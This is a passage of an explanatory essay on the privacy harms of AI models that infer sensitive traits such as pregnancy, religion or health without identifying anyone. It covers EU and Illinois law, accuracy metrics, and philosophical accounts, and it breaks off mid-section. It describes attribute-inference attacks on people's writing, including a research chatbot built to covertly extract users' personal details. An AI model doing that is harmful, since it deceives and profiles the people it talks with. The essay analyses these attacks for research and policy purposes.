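# Harms from AI that infers sensitive attributes without identifying anyone

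## Knowing who someone is and knowing what they are

Attribute inference means using information about a person to deduce a trait they have not stated. Neighbours do it to one another, and advertisers have done it with purchase records for decades. AI models now do it from a paragraph of ordinary writing or a single photograph, at low cost and for any number of strangers. Privacy law developed mostly around identification, which means finding out which person a record belongs to. Inference and identification often occur together, but either can happen without the other.

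Suppose a woman posts on a cooking forum under an invented username. She writes that the smell of frying onions has begun to turn her stomach and that she has given up coffee and wine for now, and she asks whether a certain soft cheese is safe. She does not mention a pregnancy. The forum's owner runs every post through a language model, which labels her "probably pregnant". An advertising service connected to the forum then starts showing her account prams and vitamins, and stops showing it job adverts. Nobody at the forum or the service knows her name or tries to find it out.

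Identification means establishing which particular person a text, image or record belongs to, and in this case it has not taken place. Singling out has. To single someone out is to isolate them from everyone else so as to treat them differently, with or without a name, and the username is quite enough for that, since the adverts for prams reach her and not the other members. Categorisation means assigning a person to a group, such as an age band or an ethnicity, without establishing who they are; the service has done this too, by filing her account under expectant mothers. The model's own step was attribute inference, because she had not stated the trait. And the trait is a sensitive attribute, one whose exposure commonly brings discrimination or danger. Health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation are the usual examples, and pregnancy belongs under health. (Usage varies here. *Hidden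 Signals in Language* (2026), a study of Reddit comments, equates sensitive attributes with legally protected characteristics, but its own examples include personality type, which few laws protect.)

Small changes to the case show that these acts can occur separately. If the woman ticks a box marked "expecting" in her profile, the service can categorise her without inferring anything. If the forum keeps only a monthly total of probable pregnancies and discards the individual results, the model has inferred a trait for each author but the forum has singled nobody out. A cousin who reads the forum and recognises the story about the onions has identified her, but may learn nothing about her health that the family did not already know. The advertising service could recognise her browser from one website to the next without attaching any trait to it.

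Regulators do not always separate finding a person from isolating one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, uses "identify" for both. In its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. One of its examples is a street on live CCTV where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Under the EDPB's usage, that description identifies the person, though no viewer knows the name. Engineers tend to use the word more narrowly. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023), a paper on face and gait data, distinguishes "identity inference", which reveals the individual's identity, from "attribute inference", which reveals only a particular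 private fact such as age, sex or a medical condition. Much of the disagreement about how serious unnamed profiling is depends on which usage a writer has in mind, so it is better to use "identification" for finding the person and "singling out" for isolating them.

### Four settings

The woman on the forum writes under a pseudonym. Anyone who can read her posts can run the inference, including people with no connection to the forum. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version of this threat, in which an adversary scrapes a large forum or obtains leaked chat logs, then gives a model everything one user has written. Her account persists, so any trait someone infers can stay attached to it, and each new post adds evidence.

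A system with a camera can infer attributes of passers-by who have no account and have written nothing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example, taken from an older opinion by the EU's privacy regulators, of an advertising display that changes its adverts according to the viewer's age or gender. The display singles out the viewer while they stand there, though the operator might not keep any data afterwards. Age and gender are mild cases. The Commission's *Recital 16* page, which reproduces the EU's definition of biometric categorisation, lists possible categories ranging from hair colour and tattoos to personality traits, language and religion.

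The company running a chatbot holds the user's conversation, and often an email address or payment details as well. Users partly want the chatbot to make inferences about them. An assistant that infers its user is pregnant can leave soft cheese out of recipes, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats such inference as both central to personalisation and a privacy risk. The risk is hard for users to see. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) points out that a conversation can expose traits people haven't openly disclosed. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from snippets of text, and the participants did little better than chance. A chatbot's operator can also steer the conversation towards personal details. Staab and colleagues built a chatbot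 whose public task was to be an engaging companion and whose hidden task was to extract the user's age, sex and place of residence. For ethical reasons, they tested it only on simulated users.

In the remaining setting, an organisation already knows who the person is and infers only the trait, as when an employer has a signed application or a bank has a customer at the counter. The EDPB describes a bank whose anonymised loan records show that people with a certain combination of attributes tend not to repay. The bank applies the pattern to a new applicant, who was never in those records, and rates the applicant a high risk. Since the bank already knows the applicant's identity, the applicant could complain only about the inference or its use.

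Inferring an attribute is easy to confuse with searching for it. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes attribute inference, where a model deduces something from innocuous material, from direct attribute aggregation, where it collects facts that are already public but scattered. In its example of aggregation, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. This is dangerous because pets' names serve as answers to password-recovery questions, but the tool did not have to deduce the name.

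### From a classifier for each trait to one general model

Before large language models, anyone who wanted to predict a trait had to start with a sample of people for whom they already knew the answer. They turned those people's texts or habits into numbers, fitted a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) to the sample, and then applied it to others. Each additional trait needed its own labels (the known answers) and usually its own classifier. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this with Facebook Likes, browsing histories and music listening records. The supply of labels was the main limit. Staab and colleagues found only one commonly used source of labelled English texts for profiling authors, a yearly competition whose datasets covered one to three traits, generally gender and age.

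The old method still works. *Hidden Signals in Language* uses logistic regression and decision trees, about the simplest classifiers there are, and they often beat a naive guess at traits such as gender and country of origin. But it is no longer necessary. Staab and colleagues wrote a single set of instructions, inserted a Reddit user's comments into it, and asked for eight traits together: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives the procedure a formal statement. For a text t, the attacker builds a prompt

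P(t) = prefix + t + suffix

and the model M returns a list of traits a, each with a guessed value v:

M(P(t)) = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₖ, vₖ)}

The attacker tries to choose M and P to guess as many values correctly as possible, on average over users. This goal is the same whichever traits are guessed. To switch from income to religion, the attacker changes a word in the prefix. Previously, the switch would have required a new dataset.

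The model doesn't need labels because it has already learned a lot about how people write and live. Staab and colleagues give the example of a commuter who complains online about a nasty intersection where he always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre, though nobody had trained it specifically to detect people from Melbourne. Inference works on any text somebody supplies, so the commuter doesn't have to appear in the model's training data. This separates it from memorisation, the better-known privacy problem in which a model reproduces passages from the text it learned from.

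So far, AI has expanded the reach of these inferences more than it has improved their accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that the best general model was only slightly better than purpose-trained classifiers at distinguishing Republicans from Democrats on single texts, though its lead grew when they pooled everything a user had written. Staab and colleagues estimated that models make such inferences at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and in a 240th of the time. Inferences once worth making only about valuable targets are now worth making about ordinary people, such as everyone on a cooking forum.

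### How to read the accuracy figures

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it means little without a baseline, the score from guessing. Lee and colleagues studied debating-site users who were about half Republicans and half Democrats, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and a model with 60% accuracy would be doing rather poorly. The same 60% would be remarkable for place of birth, which has hundreds of possible answers.

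For uncommon traits, the important figure is the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait. If the cooking forum has 10,000 members and 200 are pregnant, the base rate is 2%. A model that correctly flags 90% of the pregnant members and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 180 people who are pregnant and 980 who are not. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the trait, would be 180 out of 1,160, or about 16%. The model would be 90% accurate, but a program that always answered "not pregnant" would be 98% accurate.

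On a forum for couples trying to conceive, where 20% of members are pregnant, the same model's positive predictive value rises to 69%. A positive predictive value measured in one population therefore does not carry over to another, and a claim that a model "can tell" who is pregnant is incomplete unless it specifies the population. A system with a poor positive predictive value can still do harm. On the cooking forum, 980 people who are not pregnant would stop seeing job adverts because the model labelled them pregnant.

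AUC, a common measure in studies of faces, is the chance that a classifier scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing classifiers but a poor guide to how many of the people flagged have the trait. Some studies of text, including Lee and colleagues', instead report F1, which combines the positive predictive value with the share of true cases caught. When two classes are equally common, guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5.

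Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's first guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is how often one of its first three guesses is right. Top-3 accuracy is still a demanding test when the model is guessing the town where someone lives, but it tests nothing when a trait has only two possible values, because three guesses can cover both.

Accuracy figures also depend on where the correct answers came from. Lee and colleagues used the party that debaters declared on their profiles, but for Reddit they had to infer party from users' standing in partisan communities. Staab and colleagues labelled the Reddit profiles themselves after reading them, so the accuracy they report measures agreement with careful human readers, who may be wrong about the author.

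### Two laws and three positions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers personal data, defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", but not anonymous data. Article 9 gives the strongest protection to special category data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religious belief and sexual orientation.

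The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) explains that the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, the highest of which is unacceptable. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. They include a ban on systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as faces or gait, to work out their race, their politics, their religion or philosophical convictions, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life.

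Both laws bear on the woman on the forum only if somebody settles what kind of wrong, if any, the service has done her. One view is that identifying people is worse than sorting them without names, because a name ties a person to an employer, a family, the police and every other record that carries it. Another is that the inferred trait is itself the harm, because she lost the job adverts over the pregnancy and the service would have treated her no worse had it known who she was. A third view, from statistics, is that a link between pregnancy and a sudden dislike of coffee is general knowledge about people, and that learning it does not breach her privacy, even when somebody can then apply it to her.

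## The case that identification is the more serious act

People who consider identification the more serious act argue that an identity links separate records about a person, while an inferred category adds at most one more entry to them. Suppose the owner of a cooking forum infers from a woman's posts about onions and soft cheese that she is probably pregnant. That label alone would not reveal who she is, because it fits 200 members of the forum equally well. But if the owner finds out who she is, anyone who has the posts under her name can combine them with her address, her employer and whatever a data broker sells about her.

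An identity also connects moments. Take two cameras, one in a railway station and one outside a clinic. If both merely estimate the age of everyone who passes, the operator ends up with two lists of ages and cannot tell whether anyone is on both. If both compute a face template, a string of numbers that represents a face closely enough to match it with other pictures of the same face, the operator can connect the two sightings, and with more cameras can reconstruct a person's day. This takes no name. The ability to recognise the same person again is enough, so the argument covers more than putting names to faces. It also suggests that identification tends to bring categories along with it. Somebody who can follow a stranger to a mosque, a dialysis unit or a union office learns the stranger's religion, health or politics without a model to infer them, whereas somebody who knows only that a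 passer-by is in her thirties cannot work back to the person. (Several traits together can sometimes single one person out, but one trait rarely does.)

Identification can also be harder to undo than the inference of a category, which may stop applying when a pregnancy ends or a shopper walks away from an advertising display. *Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (Marshalkin, 2026), a paper on how the law should treat software that guesses people's ages, gives three reasons for protecting data about bodies more strictly than other data: nobody can reset a compromised face, a camera can capture one without consent, and such data correlate with sensitive attributes. European regulators reasoned similarly about Clearview AI, a company that built a searchable database of billions of face images. The French and Italian authorities each fined it €20 million, and the French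 authority called its face templates "particularly sensitive, especially because they are linked to our physical identity".

The argument also concerns the state, which has to find people before it can arrest, prosecute or deport them. Police who run face recognition on a demonstration get a list of people they can track down, whereas estimating the ages of the crowd only tells them about it as a group. One reason the recitals of the AI Act (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) give for restricting live face recognition by police is that it may make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling.

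The argument fits cameras in public places better than it fits accounts. The woman's label persists after she leaves the forum for the day because the service has attached it to her username. A defender can answer that the username causes the harm, since a label affects nobody until something ties it to a particular person, and a forum that discarded its usernames could safely keep any number of labels. That is fair, but it means that singling someone out can be enough to harm them. The argument also hardly addresses the complaint of the bank customer in the EDPB's example, who willingly gave her name at the counter and objects only to what the bank concluded about her.

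### Who counts as identifiable

European data protection law starts from identification, since the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Under Recital 26, which sets out this exclusion, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder of the data, or anybody else, is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. Singling out is one such means, so data can be personal without including a name. The forum's posts, stored under usernames, are almost certainly personal data in the forum's hands, while a monthly total of probable pregnancies would not be.

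Until recently it was unclear whether data that are personal for one organisation are personal for every organisation that receives them. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). After Banco Popular Español collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. The SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte after pseudonymising them, which means replacing identifying details with codes. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about the transfer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the Supervisor's decision, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and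 sent the case back.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the recipient cannot in practice link the codes to people, the data may be anonymous for the recipient while remaining personal for the sender. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a commentary in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, calls this the "relative" approach to personal data. The case arose under the separate regulation that binds EU institutions, but *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the GDPR defines personal data identically.

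Suppose the forum replaces its usernames with random codes and sends the posts to an analytics firm, which returns a guess about health or religion for each code. Under the ruling, if the firm has no reasonable means of tracing the codes, it may not be handling personal data, in which case the GDPR's protections for sensitive data would not bind it. They would still bind the forum, which holds the key to the codes. The Court also held that the duty to inform people depends on what the sender knew when it collected the data, so the forum would have to tell its members about the transfer whether or not the firm could trace them.

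Two points limit how far a company could exploit this. First, the Court of Justice found that comments expressing personal opinions are by their nature linked to their authors, and that the supervisor did not need to examine their content, purpose or effects to establish that link. Forum posts that express opinions would presumably relate to their authors in the same way, so the only remaining question would be whether anyone can identify who wrote them. Second, Deloitte was valuing a bank's resolution and was not sending anything back to individual commenters, whereas the advertising service shows prams to one account. The judgment does not settle a case like the advertising one, and the EDPB's draft guidance on anonymisation would count the woman as identified there, since the service can tell her apart from others and treat her differently.

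### When a face becomes biometric data

Once data are personal, identification matters at two further points in the GDPR. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as the product of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, where the result would "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. Under recital 51, photographs therefore count as biometric data only after technical processing that allows identification. Even when data can identify someone, Article 9 gives them special protection as biometric data only if somebody processes them "for the purpose of" uniquely identifying a person.

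In its 2019 guidelines on video devices (paragraphs 80 and 81), the EDPB concluded that Article 9 does not cover a system that detects physical characteristics in order to classify people, for example by age or gender, and creates no templates for recognising them. According to Marshalkin, this has become the main legal basis for age estimation in Europe. The exception holds only if the operator processes no other special category data, so it is unlikely to help someone who sorts passers-by by ethnicity. The same guidelines also discuss a shop that wants to recognise a returning customer in order to continue a personalised advertisement. The EDPB treats that as identification from the outset, with or without a name, which is very close to the argument about the two cameras.

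The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reached a similar conclusion in 2022, after working with Yoti, a British company that estimates ages from faces. It found that Yoti's method involved no special category data, because nobody was using the method to identify individuals uniquely. The ICO did not decide whether the method produces biometric data under the capacity test, because it had declared that question outside the project's scope. Its 2024 guidance is less reassuring for companies. Under that guidance, information may be biometric if it could identify someone, "even if not your intention" and however briefly it exists. In later guidelines on police use of face recognition, the EDPB also took a broader view of biometric data, and some national authorities now read the 2019 exception more narrowly.

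In July 2025 the French regulator, the CNIL, took a different approach to cameras that tobacco shops had begun to install to estimate customers' ages. The cameras processed images on the spot, recognised nobody and stored nothing. The CNIL declared them "neither necessary nor proportionate" without deciding whether they processed biometric data. It objected that they analysed every customer continuously. Marshalkin contrasts this with checks that users start themselves, as with Yoti, and notes that the CNIL's own 2022 guidance accepts online age estimation from faces if the user consents and the processing stays local. So the two regulators may well be consistent. But the tobacco-shop decision is a problem for the view that briefly categorising people without identifying them does no harm worth regulating.

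### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act's definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's wording about unique identification. In its consultation draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the European Commission explains that the Act is meant to cover systems that use people's bodies and behaviour for purposes other than recognising them. Under this definition, faces, voices, gait and typing rhythm can all supply biometric data.

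| Practice | Treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Police identify people remotely and in real time in public places | Ban, with three exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Anyone infers race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from an individual's biometric data | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| Other remote identification, such as police searches of recorded footage | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
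| Anyone infers ethnic origin, health or genetic traits from biometric data | Notice to the people exposed | 2 August 2026 |
| | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Anyone sorts people by age or gender from biometric data | Notice to the people exposed | 2 August 2026 |
| Anyone infers traits from the content of text | None of the biometric rules | |

Police may use live identification in public only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use it for any of these purposes. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect will need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except when they are first establishing who a suspect is.

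The ban on inferring traits, in Article 5(1)(g), has five conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by a privacy think tank, sets them out, and all five must hold at once:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system is a biometric categorisation system, meaning that its purpose is to assign people to categories.
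3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. It does so to deduce or infer one of the listed traits.

Each condition narrows the ban. The definition of a categorisation system excludes features that are ancillary to another service and technically necessary to it, such as a filter that lets shoppers see how glasses would look on them. The ban does not cover a system that characterises a crowd as a whole. The Forum treats cameras that estimate each person's age, gender and ethnicity to count demographics as group-level analysis outside the ban, but the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices list them as individual categorisation, and the Commission's reading seems safer to follow. The ban also leaves out the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which developers use to check whether their training data represent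 all groups.

The fifth condition matters most here. The ban covers six kinds of trait, but Article 9 of the GDPR protects several others, including health, genetic data and ethnic origin. In the EU, a system that infers someone's religion from their face is illegal, while one that infers a disease from their walk is only classed as high-risk. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a system that sorts patients into early and advanced stages of disease by their gait. Few people would want to ban that, which may explain the omission, but the ban also leaves out systems that infer illness in job applicants, though these would still face the GDPR, employment law and the Act's other rules. The line between race and ethnic origin is harder to defend. The draft also classes as high-risk an airport camera system that categorises travellers by ethnic origin, although most people would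 struggle to say how this differs from inferring their race.

Makers and users of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements such as human oversight and risk management. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements for biometric systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready. Systems on the market by the new deadline will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

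The duty to give notice has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). It is the only rule that covers every biometric categorisation system, including those that estimate only age or gender. An exhibition that sorts visitors into age groups could comply by putting a visible sign at each entrance. The duty is light. The AI Act requires operators to disclose that the system is running but not why, and it exempts police who use such systems lawfully to investigate crime (European Commission, 2026). Giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

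None of these rules covers inference from prose. Under the Commission's draft, a system that infers emotions from how somebody types uses biometric data, but one that infers them from the typed text does not. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page also excludes from the biometric rules a content moderation tool that scans text and pictures, even if what it finds may reveal political opinions. The draft also excludes categorisation by social media activity. The language model that labelled the woman "probably pregnant" therefore falls outside the ban, the high-risk category for biometrics and the duty of notice, and would do so even if it had labelled her a Muslim or a lesbian. The forum would have broken the law if it had inferred the same things from her typing rhythm.

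The AI Act's tiers only partly support the view that identification is worse. The ban on live identification applies only to the police and has exceptions, while the ban on inferring religion or sexual orientation from bodies applies to everyone, with no exception for catching terrorists. The Act does not ban a shopping centre from running face recognition on its visitors, although Article 9 of the GDPR would usually stop it. On the other hand, the Act is lenient towards categories that help the police find somebody. The Commission's draft describes officers who filter crime-scene footage for a thin woman in her mid-thirties with light skin, dark hair and brown eyes. It treats this as categorisation at most, although the officers are trying to find one woman.

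### Illinois and the scan of face geometry

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and its most heavily litigated statute on faces is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a biometric identifier, and it lets individuals sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Its list of identifiers includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" and excludes photographs. That phrase does not mention the purpose of the scan, so the statute seems not to distinguish between identifying people and sorting them.

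Marshalkin reads it that way, and reports that courts have consistently applied the law to face geometry taken from photographs regardless of the intended use, citing *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022). The case supports the point about photographs, because Onfido asked a federal court in Illinois to dismiss the claim on the grounds that its data came from photographs, and the judge refused. But Onfido's software checked identities by comparing the picture on an identity document with a picture of the person's face. The judge did not have to consider a system that only sorts people, and ruled only that the claim could go ahead.

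In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying someone. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software computed a "face signature", a string of numbers, for each face it found and compared it with the stored templates of users who had switched on tag suggestions. Zellmer had no template, so his signature matched nothing. The court ruled for Meta because, on the evidence, these signatures could not identify him.

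That is a capacity test much like the one in Article 4(14) of the GDPR, and it would probably protect the maker of an age estimator that cannot recognise anyone. But the Ninth Circuit's reading of an Illinois statute does not bind Illinois courts, where a plaintiff could still argue that measuring a face is enough.

### Can an age estimator recognise a face?

A capacity test requires someone to find out what a system can do. An age estimator converts a photograph into a set of numbers at each layer of its network, and only the last step produces an age. The system discards the earlier numbers within milliseconds. If they carry enough information to tell one person from another, the system might be processing biometric data without anyone intending it.

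Marshalkin measured this for 14 models, including age estimators, models that detect gender, emotion or fake faces, three general-purpose vision models, and, for comparison, the face recognition model ArcFace. Marshalkin discloses working for Sumsub, which makes two of the models (an age estimator and a sex estimator).

The test used three standard collections of paired photographs. Half the pairs show the same person and half show two different people, and the task is to tell which. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the easiest, has 6,000 pairs of mostly news photographs. AgeDB-30 pairs pictures taken thirty years apart, and CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile. Marshalkin averaged each layer's numbers over the image, compared the two results for each pair, and kept each model's best-performing layer.

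The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly declares to be the same person, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it misses. A stricter setting lowers the first and raises the second, so standards specify both. The American federal standard for checking identities, NIST SP 800-63-4, allows one false match in 10,000 and recommends missing fewer than 5% of same-person pairs. The FIDO Alliance, which certifies login devices, sets the same limits, and the EU's border system allows one false match in 2,000 and fewer than 1% of same-person pairs missed. LFW has only 3,000 pairs of different people, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000 reliably, so Marshalkin mainly reports results at a false match rate of 1%, 100 times the American limit.

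| Model | LFW: missed at 1% false matches | AgeDB-30: missed at 1% | CFP-FP: missed at 1% | LFW: missed at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 0.23% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Perception Encoder (general vision) | 20.8% | 97.6% | 79.7% | 56.7% |
| Sumsub's age estimator | 26.8% | 97.2% | 80.4% | 63.7% |
| FairFace (age, gender and race) | 57.4% | 98.4% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| SSR-Net (age) | 95.0% | 98.1% | 97.1% | 99.4% |

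Marshalkin concludes that age estimation models cannot identify individuals and that they perform "at or near chance". This is right for the weaker models but not for Sumsub's own age estimator, which recognised 73% of the true pairs on LFW while wrongly matching 1% of the others. Random guessing would recognise only 1% of true pairs at that setting. The paper also puts the age estimators two orders of magnitude short of regulatory requirements, but that is the gap between the best of them and ArcFace. Measured against the 5% limit itself, the best age estimator misses about 13 times as many pairs as the limit allows at the required setting, which would still make it useless at a border.

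An age estimator might still help a shop recognise its regular customers. Suppose the shop stored the estimator's numbers for 50 regulars, which age estimators do not normally do, and compared each arrival with them. If the LFW figures carried over to its camera, it would recognise a returning regular about three times in four and produce a wrong match in about two searches out of five. No court would accept that as evidence, but it might be good enough for aiming an advertisement. The ICO's guidance leaves out such cases because its test is whether the information alone identifies somebody accurately, regardless of how few people the system has to choose from. Marshalkin's thresholds therefore suit the legal question but are too strict for the broader worry about tracking. However, the results on the harder collections suggest that even this modest ability would fail once customers turned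 their heads.

### When the purpose changes

The most common objection to treating categorisation leniently is that an operator's purpose can change after the cameras are installed. An operator who estimates ages today can add face recognition tomorrow, and people walking past would see the same camera. Protection under Article 9 would depend on the operator's intention, which nobody outside the company can observe.

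Marshalkin tests whether somebody who obtains an age estimator could adapt it to recognise faces. Marshalkin froze each model, added a small final stage, and trained that stage on photographs labelled by identity. The share of LFW pairs that Sumsub's age estimator missed at a 1% false match rate fell from 27% to 2%. On AgeDB-30 it fell only from 97% to 67%, and on CFP-FP from 80% to 28%. At the stricter American setting, the modified model still missed 17%, 91% and 68% of pairs on the three collections. So the age estimator's internal numbers hold a good deal of information about identity, though much less than a purpose-built system extracts.

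Marshalkin replies that if the possibility of training a new model made an age estimator's internal numbers biometric, every photograph would be biometric too, which no regulator accepts. A photograph contains all the information that any face recogniser could extract from it, yet under recital 51 it is not biometric data until somebody processes it for recognition. Once somebody trains the new model, the law can treat the result as a face recognition system.

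This works as an argument about definitions, but the public worries less about the age estimator than about the pictures. An operator who keeps its footage can run a face recogniser over it a year later, even if the original software was poor at telling people apart. Defenders of the identification view can answer that the GDPR restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, that Article 9 applies as soon as the operator sets out to recognise anyone, and that an operator who deletes each image within a second has nothing left to reuse. Deletion is the best of these safeguards because it does not depend on catching an operator who later decides to identify people. But it does not answer the CNIL's objection to the tobacco-shop cameras, which stored nothing.

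## The case that the inferred trait is itself the harm

People who think the inferred trait is itself the harm can point to the woman on the cooking forum. She lost the job adverts because of the label and would also have lost them if the service had known her name, so it seems odd to judge how serious the act was by whether anyone learned her name.

Writers who start from this thought disagree about what exactly the wrong is, and therefore about which cases count.

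### Reachable without a name

In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people had wanted anonymity because it made them hard to reach, an idea Nissenbaum had proposed in 1999. Without a name, it was hard for others to knock on a person's door, telephone her or punish her for what she had said. Since a name was the usual means of reaching someone, people came to treat the lack of a name as the protection itself.

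Online services have broken that connection. A company that knows a customer only by a number can recognise her each time she returns, look up what it has recorded or inferred about her, and decide what to offer her and at what price. Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that when a company replaces names with permanent codes and calls the result anonymous, its customers have lost what made anonymity valuable.

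Defenders of the identification view could accept most of this, since they already object to an operator recognising the same person again. The disagreement is over what the company can learn once it can reach her. On the identification view, the danger is that recognising someone lets a company link existing records about her. Barocas and Nissenbaum add that a company can often do without those records. Statisticians at Target, an American retailer, could estimate from a customer's shopping that she was probably pregnant, so she would not have been protected even if her hospital had kept her medical file perfectly secure.

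Reachability explains the forum case well, but it explains some other cases less well. An advertising display can reach a passer-by only while she stands in front of it, and a bank has little need for a secret code to reach an applicant who has given her name.

### Other people's data

Target had learned its pattern from the minority of customers who disclosed their pregnancies by joining its baby registry, and it then applied the pattern to everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority: the few people who disclose a fact determine what a company can work out about everyone who resembles them. Refusing to disclose it does not help the others. In *You Are Who You Know* (2010), Alan Mislove and colleagues found that they could infer some attributes of Facebook users with high accuracy when only 20% of users had revealed theirs. People who refuse are even worse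 off with a general language model, because it may have learned the pattern from the writing of people who never dealt with the company using it.

The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff proposed a separate concept of privacy for this problem in *Predictive Privacy* (2021). He argued that predicting sensitive information about a person from data about many other people violates her predictive privacy if it happens without her knowledge or against her will and leads to decisions that affect someone's well-being or freedom. The definition does not require that she be named or that the prediction be true.

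Mühlhoff leaves truth out of his account because of what he calls the prediction gap. Of the 1,160 members whom the forum's model flags, about 16% are pregnant. That figure describes the group, and treating any one member as pregnant is a further act, a kind of bet, that does not follow from the statistics. The forum makes the bet, but the woman bears the consequences if it is wrong. The 980 members whom the model wrongly flagged therefore have the same complaint as the 180 whom it rightly flagged. This departs from older ideas of privacy, under which a false guess about somebody's health reveals nothing and so looks more like defamation.

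Because anonymous data from willing people are enough to train a predictive model, Mühlhoff thinks that protection has to be collective. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), he and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier proposed restricting the purposes for which anyone may reuse a trained model, so that an employer could not take over a model that researchers had built to detect psychiatric illness. The weakness of his definition is that it also covers a bank that looks for signs of fraud, or a health service that searches its records for people at risk of a stroke, since both make sensitive predictions that people do not know about. Mühlhoff would need a further principle to distinguish these cases from the forum, presumably one about what the prediction is for.

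*Group Privacy* (2017), a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, takes the collective argument further. Its premise is that analysts are often interested in types of people rather than particular individuals. Software may assemble a group for a single purpose, and its members may never learn that they belonged to it, which leaves nobody in a position to complain. Floridi, a philosopher, compares most people to sardines, which are caught as a shoal and so have to be protected as a shoal. He argues that a group can hold a right to privacy of its own, beyond the rights of its members. Taylor, who studies data about poorer countries, gives the most worrying examples. Anonymised phone records can show where a population is moving, and somebody who wants to stop migrants or attack an ethnic minority can use that information without knowing any names. Van der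 Sloot, a legal scholar, examines how poorly group privacy fits a European human rights system built around individual complainants.

Unlike the other accounts, this one holds that a wrong can occur when nobody has been singled out. Even the forum's monthly total of probable pregnancies, to which the other accounts would probably not object, could in principle infringe the privacy of a group. But somebody has to exercise a right, and it is hard to say who would do so for people who have stopped drinking coffee, some of whom would like to be shown prams. A group right is more workable for a village or an ethnic minority, which may have leaders and a shared sense of what threatens it. Even there, the idea seems more persuasive as a reason for governments to prohibit certain uses of data than as a right that a group could enforce in court.

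### When an inference is justified

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on law and data ethics at Oxford, accept that organisations will keep making inferences but propose that organisations should have to justify them. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) starts from the observation that European data protection law gives people considerable control over the data that go into an analysis and much less over the conclusions drawn from them. Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences the "economy class" of personal data.

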